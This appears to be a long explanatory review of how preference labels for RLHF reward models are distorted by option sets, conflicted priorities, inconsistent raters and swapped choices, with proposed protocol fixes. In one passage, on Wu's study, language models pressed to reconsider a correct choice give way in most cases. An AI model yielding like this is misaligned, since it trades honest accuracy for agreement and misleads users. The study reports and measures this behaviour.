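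A good fit can also be misleading. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come from two independent sources. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. For example, a response four times as common among the chosen responses scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

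A developer can arrange this by taking every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. The formula then fits perfectly, although nobody has judged the responses. So a good fit is not evidence that people judge responses by fixed scores.

### Values that concern the whole rule

Some values concern how a rule treats many cases, so a person can't apply them to one prompt alone, even after seeing every possible response to it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) analyses what happens when a person with such values answers questions about single cases. The examples are mostly simple allocation problems, such as deciding who should receive a kidney. Flanigan and Si argue that the results also apply to language models, because a chatbot is a rule that gives a response to every prompt.

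In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people or protecting family members. Each priority $j$ has a weight and assigns a value $u_j(F)$ to every complete rule $F$. A labeller, however, answers a question about one case $x$ and two possible outcomes, $y$ and $y'$. What the priority implies for that case is

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'}),$$

where $F_{x \to y}$ means the rule $F$ with its outcome in case $x$ changed to $y$. A positive difference favours $y$, and a negative one favours $y'$.

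For some priorities, the difference is the same whatever the rule does in other cases. Someone who wants to save the most people can choose between a group of three and a group of five without knowing about any other emergency. Flanigan and Si call such priorities perfectly separable. They prove that formulas based on fixed scores, including Bradley-Terry, are the special case in which every priority is perfectly separable and the person is never undecided.

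Equality is different because the value of one decision depends on the others. Suppose a rule must give each of two identical items to Ana or Ben, and an egalitarian values an even split at 1 and any other result at 0. Giving Ana the first item raises the value from 0 to 1 if Ben will get the second, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if Ana will. A labeller who sees only the first decision has equally strong reasons for and against giving the item to Ana, and they cancel out.

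The loss can be severe if the labeller also has a weaker priority that does favour one option. Suppose equality has 90 per cent of the weight, helping family has 10 per cent, and Ana is a relative. Equality doesn't affect either answer, so the labeller favours Ana both times. The learned rule is therefore based only on family and gives Ana everything. By the labeller's own values, that rule scores 0.10, whereas an even split scores 0.95.

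Flanigan and Si prove that when the reasons cancel exactly, the labeller's answers follow the same pattern as those of someone without the priority, apart from the amount of random error. No learning method can then recover the priority's weight from comparisons within single cases, however many labels are collected.

Exact cancellation requires a special symmetry, but labels can also mislead the learner in less symmetrical cases. Suppose someone dividing two items wants Ana to receive 55 per cent and Ben 45 per cent, and scores each outcome by the negative sum of squared deviations from these shares. An even split scores −0.005, giving everything to Ana scores −0.405, and giving everything to Ben scores −0.605. Choosing Ana for one item therefore gains 0.6 if Ben is getting the other, while choosing Ben gains 0.4 if Ana is getting the other. A labeller who averages the two possibilities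 favours Ana for both items. The learner can fit these answers perfectly with a rule that gives Ana everything, although this person wanted something close to an even split.

Equal treatment requires a rule to handle matching cases alike. A labeller may not mind whether a chatbot tells jokes about politicians, as long as it treats both main parties the same way. If this labeller sees only a joke and a polite refusal for one party, they have no basis for choosing between them. Proportionality is also hard to judge from a single response. A male doctor is fine in any one story, but a labeller could reasonably object if nearly all of a chatbot's stories about doctors had one.

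The proofs assume that people answer each question without regard to their other answers. But real labellers who remember giving the first item to Ana may give the second to Ben. Their answers would then depend on the order of the questions, and a learner that assigns fixed scores would treat this as noise. Flanigan and Si also suggest that some apparent inconsistency in preference data may come from priorities of this kind.

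They propose asking people to describe their priorities in words and using comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. This would help in the 55 to 45 example, because a learner given the target shares could interpret the preference for Ana correctly. It would not help where the reasons cancel exactly. There the labeller has to see several decisions at once, such as the replies about both political parties.

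### When a person's own priorities conflict

A forced choice can also misrepresent people whose priorities all apply to the single case but favor different options. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted support for each option separately, giving totals $s^+$ and $s^-$. The person is indifferent if $s^+ + s^-$ falls below a threshold, because nothing important is at stake. The person is conflicted if enough is at stake but the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$ is too small a fraction of their sum.

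Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag might have support of 0.02 on each side. If both thresholds are 0.25, this person is indifferent, because the sum is only 0.04. Someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers might have support of 0.40 and 0.36. With the same thresholds, this person is conflicted, because the sum is 0.76 and the difference is only about 5 per cent of it. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in support, which is close to zero in both cases, so it predicts a nearly even split each time.

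Flanigan and Si's human evidence comes from 20 interviews that Keswani and colleagues (2025) conducted about kidney allocation. One participant had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would live 10 more years and a patient with no dependents who would live 20 more. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard. They found some in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in at least two of the three choices in eight interviews.

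The interviews show that people often hesitate, but people commonly hedge in ordinary speech, and asking them to talk through a choice encourages them to consider both sides. Flanigan and Si also cite McElfresh and colleagues (2021), whose participants often used an "undecided" option when they had one. Neither result shows how people answer when they have to pick a side on the form.

Flanigan and Si therefore simulated people answering in several ways. Each person had five perfectly separable priorities, one for each feature of the candidates for a benefit. Flanigan and Si then learned a rule from the answers, assuming that they followed the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much value the learned rule lost, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst choices available.

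| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules usually made good choices, even though the estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. In two of the three conditions, the errors leaned in a consistent direction. When simulated people followed their most important priority, the learner overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs. When they favoured candidates like themselves, the estimated weights were skewed towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs. A developer who only wants reasonable decisions on typical cases might accept these errors. They are a bigger problem for a developer who publishes the weights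 as a statement of what people value, because the weights partly reflect how people cope with hard questions.

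## Which effects to remove, which to record, and how

A developer who finds that labels change with the options shown can try to remove the effect, or record its cause for use in training. The right choice depends on why the labels changed. If a labeller finds a subtly wrong answer credible because a ridiculous one is shown beside it, the label is a mistake. But if a third answer mentions a drug interaction the labeller had never heard of, the changed label may be better than the original.

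### When a changed choice makes sense

Economists often assume that someone who picks an option from a large set will still pick it from a smaller set that contains it. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, described sensible people who break this rule. A dinner guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but not when it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. Another person accepts a distant acquaintance's offer of tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

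Luce and Raiffa gave an earlier example in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in an unfamiliar restaurant can have salmon or a more expensive steak, and he orders the salmon because he doubts that the cook can make a good steak. The waiter then tells him that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man dislikes both, but he takes them as a sign that the cook is skilled and switches to steak.

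The diner and the tea drinker changed their minds because of what they learned from the menu, the diner about the kitchen and the tea drinker about the host. The dinner guest chose differently because the menu had made taking an apple a different act, though the guest had learned nothing new about apples.

Like the diner, a labeller can learn something relevant from an added option. Suppose response A warns that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol, and response B omits the warning but reads better. A labeller who doesn't know about the danger may prefer B, then switch to A after reading a third response that explains it. Hiding the third response would bring back the worse label, so the developer should instead give every labeller the missing fact. If adding the third response still shifts their preferences, the shift must have another cause.

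In the apple example, the actor's alternatives affect the label. A household robot that takes the last apple from a family's bowl has behaved worse than one that takes one of ten, and people should label the two clips differently. A reward model can learn the difference only if its input includes the number of apples, so the developer should keep this effect in the labels and record how many apples were in the bowl.

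### Describing the options more fully

Describing the options more fully can make such choices consistent. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so a guest can like one and not the other. Likewise, "8/2 when 5/5 was available" and "8/2 when 10/0 was available" are different offers, so their rejection rates of 44 and 9 per cent do not conflict.

The problem with redescription is that it can make any choices consistent. If the description of each option includes everything else on the screen, no option appears in two different sets, so no two choices can contradict each other. Sen therefore thought the approach was hopeless for checking consistency between menus. A reward model that gave a response a separate score for each set it appeared in would also learn nothing about one set from labels on another. Ten responses can form 210 different sets of four,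 and each response appears in 84 of them, so the model would need 840 scores instead of ten.

Redescription is therefore useful only when the description is short and the developer commits to it before looking at the labels. The intention factor in Falk and Fischbacher's theory is a good example, because it is simple enough that Hinz and Nicklisch could show where it fails.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a criterion that leaves the descriptions alone. Let $C(X,d)$ be what a person chooses from the set $X$ under conditions $d$, such as the order of the options. Then $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if

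$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X.$$

In words, the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. An analyst may first discard situations in which evidence suggests the person misunderstood the options. The criterion does not rank taking an apple against taking nothing, because the guest chooses each once.

Labels are too noisy for a rule that allows no exceptions, but a developer could apply a looser version and trust only the orderings that a majority supports in every option set tested. In Wedell's gambles, more people chose A than B with either decoy, so A ranks above B. The 8/2 offer has no fixed rank against both players getting nothing, because most of the Hamburg responders rejected it in some games and accepted it in others.

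This is a cautious way to decide which labels to rely on, but it gives only an ordering, and reinforcement learning needs numerical scores. Even when the order of A and B is reliable, the score gap in Wedell's figures could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.96.

### What the labels are for

Two developers could reasonably treat the same shift differently because they want different things from their labellers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. Under "extension", they should judge as the system's designers would. Under "evidence", they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under "authority", their decision counts because they represent the public, whether or not that decision matches some independent standard.

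Real projects differ in this way. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers. In its 2022 project, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as an evidence role. For the authority role, he points to "jury learning" (Gordon and colleagues, 2022), in which a developer chooses which groups should determine a verdict, and in what proportions.

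Coyne does not discuss option sets, but the roles have fairly clear implications for them. The first two columns of the table are his, and the third is inferred from them.

| Question for the labeller | Recommended role | What to do if other options shift the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Remove the shift, unless the other option supplied relevant information |
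| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about community views | Record it, since views that vary are part of the finding |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | Ask the designers which answer they endorse |
| Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | Authority | Accept the answer, but choose the options fairly |

The last row is difficult. A developer who corrects labels because they look inconsistent gives the labellers little authority. But the developer can also influence the labels by choosing which responses to show. Choosing responses at random, or having the labellers' representatives approve the choice, would be easier to defend than showing whatever the language model happened to produce.

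Many instructions don't make the labeller's role clear. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a contractor could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Labellers who interpret the instruction differently may also react differently to the same third response. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate qualities, each with its own labellers, instructions and rules for combining answers. This takes more computing power, and the developer has to decide how much each quality should count.

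### Filtering out inconsistent labellers

Removing an effect often means removing the people who show it. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. Both use scales that run up to 100.

They first looked for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. 20 per cent of the PRISM pairs and 36 per cent of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. In their robustness check, which used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the figure was 55 per cent. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness,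 and a reworded version at 0.

The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM responses by likely cause. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion, as with the greeting. In 14, the person had probably formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only the inconsistent ratings, and the causes are the researchers' interpretation.

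To see whether inconsistency affects harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random samples of the same size from all that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme doesn't help predict how the person will rate it. Raters below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than those above it, and the correlation between the ratio and a person's average rating was −0.65.

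The researchers then simulated small labelling projects by drawing five raters at a time and taking the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, meaning a rating above 50. Filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The appendix instead gives counts of 17 prompts that flipped when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. These counts do not clearly match the percentage. The researchers also did not compare the results with those from a random half of the raters, which would show how many verdicts flip just because five people are a small sample.

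The ratio has a deeper problem: it compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who gives 5 to a question about clearing their browsing history and 95 to a question about finding an ex-partner's address has high variance within the privacy theme without contradicting themselves, while someone who gives every privacy question 80 looks perfectly consistent. The filter may therefore remove some of the most careful readers, and this could also explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

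Even so, the result is a reason for caution about filtering by consistency, which moved the average verdict towards the stricter raters. A developer who wants evidence about a fact might accept that shift if the consistent raters also turn out to be more accurate, but one who treats labellers as representatives would be removing people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting by consistency leads to a better reward model.

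### When labellers do not notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some of the choices, participants saw a new page with one response labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

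In 200 swaps, people objected 18 times, or 9 per cent (95 per cent interval 6 to 14). Eleven of the 50 participants objected at least once. Nine more who had not objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. One participant chose a response about why Lucifer is called "morning star", was shown the other response instead, and praised it as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors.

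Probably more than 9 per cent of participants noticed that the response shown was not the one they had picked. Participants were counted only if they said so in their written explanation, and some may have suspected a technical fault and carried on. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the response on the screen. The page also showed only one response, so participants could not look back at the pair.

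The experiment shows that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to check them, since most will explain a choice they never made. It does not show that one label in eleven, or ten in eleven, is wrong, because ordinary labelling software records the original click. Wu found a related weakness in language models. When Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they rejected, nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu correctly told the models which response they had chosen and then pressed them to reconsider, the typical model gave way in 91 per cent of cases.

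Wu also trained reward models on data with a random share of the labels reversed. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy on test pairs by less than one point, so a routine check would not reveal the damage. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses had halved by the time 16 per cent of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33 per cent for a larger one.

Bradley-Terry explains why the order outlasts the gap. If a fraction $s$ of labels is reversed at random, a true preference of $p$ appears in the data as

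$$p(1-s) + (1-p)s.$$

A 70 per cent preference becomes 66 per cent when $s$ is 0.1 and 58 per cent when it is 0.3. The score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66 and 0.32 respectively, but the right response stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong. An option-set effect of the same size can do more harm because it may push every label in the same direction. If a recurring kind of third response shifts ten percentage points of support from A to B, A's share falls from 55 to 45 per cent. Collecting more labels in the same way then makes the wrong order look more certain.

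Close pairs, in which the two responses have similar scores, need the most protection from labelling errors. When Wu reversed 30 per cent of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps, the response that the reward model scored higher changed in 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with 23 per cent when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the largest gaps. Decoys probably also influence close pairs the most.

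Neither study varies the option set. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of single items, and Wu changed the record of a choice after people had made it. Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment in which people labelled the same pair of chatbot responses while the other responses shown with it varied. Those searches did not cover experiments that vary what labellers are told about a model's intentions, so such a study may exist. The nearest evidence comes from tests by Bakshi and colleagues and by Tripathi and colleagues, which used language models as judges.

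### Changes to the labelling protocol

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating preference labels as survey answers, which depend on the survey's design, rather than as observations of stable preferences. A developer can then ask whether changing each feature of the labelling screen changes the answers. The table lists five changes that concern the option set or the actor's alternatives.

| Change | Effect it treats | Evidence | Main cost |
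|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair among different companions | Other responses shift the label | Tested on rescue plans, medical claims and language-model judges | Hundreds of extra labels |
| Record the option set and give it to the reward model | Training averages over different option sets | Tested only with other kinds of context | Someone must choose an option set for scoring new responses |
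| Rate each response alone before comparing | Contrast between responses | Only a proposal | Three judgements per pair instead of one |
| Allow "neither" or "undecided" | Forced choices hide indifference or conflict | People use such options, but the effect on reward models is unclear | Fewer decisive labels |
| State what the agent knew and could do | Labellers guess the agent's alternatives wrongly | Related test with driving videos | The statement must be accurate, and it can steer people |

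Developers can also give near-duplicates less weight to correct the comparison pool, and train labellers or reword the question to change the rule labellers apply. They can also change how the labels are combined. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes giving each response a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in majority votes. In the simulation where a third option made RLHF reverse its preference, this method kept almost all the probability on the majority's favourite. But removing an option can still change the relative probabilities of the others. If equal majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each gets a probability of one third, and removing C gives A a probability of one. The method also uses the labels without correcting them, so it cannot undo the effect of a decoy.

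### Showing a pair among different companions

One way to test whether a third response affects labellers' preferences between A and B is to show some labellers a worse version of A beside the pair, and others a worse version of B. If the share who prefer A to B differs between the groups, the third response affects their preferences. The groups should consist of different people, because participants in Hao and Lewis's experiments showed no clear attraction effect the second time they saw a dilemma.

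Repeating an item with nothing changed measures how consistent each person is. For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. For little extra cost, a developer could change the other options shown with the item in half of these repeats. If those options affect judgments, people would change their answers more often in that half, though memory of their earlier answers would hide some of the effect.

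A test like this detects a shift but does not remove it. The simplest treatment is to show worse versions of A and of B equally often, so that neither response has a constant advantage. This balancing works only on average, so it cannot guarantee the right label for any particular pair, and it requires someone to work out which responses act as decoys for which.

### Recording the option set

Storing the identity and position of everything on the screen takes almost no resources, and it lets a developer correct an imbalance later. With Wedell's figures, the pooled score gap would be 0.88 if 90 per cent of the decoys were near A. Using the recorded option sets, the developer could estimate the gap for each kind of decoy (0.96 and 0.31) and average the two, which gives 0.63.

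Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that asking people to choose the best of three options is enough to learn which options appeal to the same people, while comparisons of two are not. In the pet example, if half of the people like dogs, half like cats, and nobody cares whether a cat is called "cat" or "feline", every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The same happens if everyone chooses at random. When people choose among all three answers, the shares are 50, 25 and 25 per cent in the first case and a third each in the second. A team that shows only pairs to avoid vote splitting loses this information.

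The more ambitious step is to give the recorded context to the reward model as an input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this using the user's purpose, rather than the option set, as the context. The paper starts from another of Sen's distinctions, in which a value judgement is "basic" if it should hold in all circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. It argues that many, perhaps most, preference labels are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

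GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response reverses when the context changes. For an essay defending pineapple on pizza, one context favours facts about nutrition and history, and another favours discussion of the effect on the food industry. The examples are designed so that a reward model can only guess without the context. Given the context, an existing model based on Mistral 7B picked the preferred response 87 per cent of the time, and 98.5 per cent after training on such examples.

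Adding context improved predictions of real votes much less. On 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the retrained model agreed with the voters 77.2 per cent of the time without context and 78.1 per cent with a plausible context written by GPT-4. Reward models also tend to ignore the context they are given. When it stated that ratings should be random, the original Mistral model still agreed with the voters 67 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for the retrained model.

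Pitis and colleagues also derive a limit on the error. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true score gap in the correct context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ the model's estimate of it, and $\hat c$ the context that the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term is the error that remains with the right context, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong one. When the context is an option set, the second term is zero during labelling because the developer knows what was on the screen. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward model scores a single new response with no option set, so the developer has to supply one, such as a fixed group of reference answers or an average over many groups. That choice is also a value judgement. A score that imitates how people judge an answer on its own might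 best serve a user who sees one answer at a time.

The labeller's own account of what mattered is an easier kind of context to collect. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two options they preferred and which features decided it. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the method treats weight as irrelevant. It then creates extra training pairs in which the two mushrooms swap weights and the label stays the same. In tasks about mushrooms and flight bookings, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than were needed with ordinary labels, and a user study found no significant increase in effort.

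The inference is risky when the features people notice depend on the pair. In Bower and Balzano's model, someone may mention only accuracy because the two answers differ most in accuracy, and still care about warmth in other comparisons. The extra pairs would then train the reward model to give warmth no weight in any comparison. Wu's participants explained choices they had not made, which is another reason to treat people's stated reasons with care.

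### Rating first, and declining to choose

A labeller could rate each response alone, before seeing the other, and then compare the two. The ratings would record the labeller's opinions before any contrast arose. If the comparison reversed the ratings, the pair would be worth checking. None of the studies described above tests whether rating first changes the later comparison.

Rating each response before comparing them has drawbacks besides the extra work. People may stick to their ratings to seem consistent, in which case the comparison adds little. The first response may also set the standard for the second, so the order of the responses should be random.

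Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button, with no penalty for using it, and advise developers to monitor how often people use it. They cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference from conflict, which suggests offering separate buttons for "it doesn't matter" and "I can't decide". A third button, "both are bad", would record that neither option is good, which a comparison between them can't show.

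These answers are useful only if training handles them sensibly. Suppose that out of 100 people, 49 prefer A, 21 prefer B and 30 are undecided. Dropping the undecided gives A 70 per cent and a score gap of 0.85. Counting each of them as half a vote for each response gives A 64 per cent and a gap of 0.58. The first figure covers only people with a preference, while the second is based on treating indecision as a sign that the responses are close. If many of the undecided feel torn, neither figure represents them well, and the developer may prefer to leave the pair out of training and ask a different question about it.

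### Telling labellers what the agent knew

The remaining change addresses perceived intentions and the actor's alternatives. Suppose a chatbot gives a traveller last year's bus times. If it had no web access, it couldn't have found the new timetable, though it could have warned that its information might be out of date. If it had access and didn't look, the same reply seems careless. Labellers who have to guess whether it had access will guess differently, and the reward model will average their guesses. A short statement on the screen, such as "the system could search the web", would at least give all labellers the same basis for judging the reply.

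The closest test is Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment, where a video meant to change beliefs about the car's ability had a small effect on the labels. Neither that experiment nor the bargaining games involved chatbot text.

It is harder to state what a language model "could have done". A developer could sample ten more responses to the same prompt and tell the labeller in a sentence whether any of them was better. This is safer than showing the responses, which would enlarge the option set and might introduce the effects the developer is trying to avoid. Even a true sentence can steer labellers if the developer decides case by case when to include it, so it should appear for every response or according to a rule fixed in advance. The dataset should include the sentence too.

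The statement should also suit the purpose of the labels. Labelers need to know about the web access if they are judging whether the system acted responsibly, but not if they are judging whether the bus times are correct. A reward model trained on labels about responsibility needs the same statement as an input. Otherwise, its training data will again contain two conflicting labels for one reply.

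### How many labels a test needs

A test of companions on chatbot text would be fairly cheap. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer A to B with one third response, and the developer wants to know whether a different third response lowers this to 50 per cent. The usual requirements are a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift if it is real. For proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of labels needed in each condition is

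$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.01} \approx 385.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. Two conditions need 770 labels in total, which cost $385 at 50 cents each. Smaller shifts need far more labels to detect. For example, a fall from 60 to 55 per cent needs about 1,530 per condition.

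The number of labels needed also depends on which decoy is shown with A and B. Showing one group a worse version of A and the other a worse version of B pushes their choices in opposite directions and keeps the number of options the same. In Wedell's gambles, A's share of the choices between A and B was 72 per cent with one decoy and 58 per cent with the other. If the effect were that large here, about 170 labels per condition would be enough, not counting those that pick the decoy.

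The formula assumes that every label comes from a different person. If each person supplies 20 labels, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1.95 times as many labels (1 + 19 × 0.05), which raises 385 to about 750. Collecting all the labels on one pair gives a clear answer, but it may not apply to other pairs. Spreading them over many pairs gives an average, in which shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, so the developer should decide beforehand which response each companion ought to favour. The developer should also randomise screen positions and task order, since the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that both the display of choices and long runs of labelling can shift preferences.

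Two more groups of labellers would help to identify the cause of a shift. One would see only A and B, plus a note of any facts the third response reveals. If this group's labels match those of people who saw the third response, those facts probably explain the shift. The other group would see all three responses and be told that different systems wrote them, which should weaken the effect if labellers are judging what the author could have done. Each extra group needs another 385 labels to detect a ten-point difference, and more if the developer expects the effect to weaken rather than disappear.
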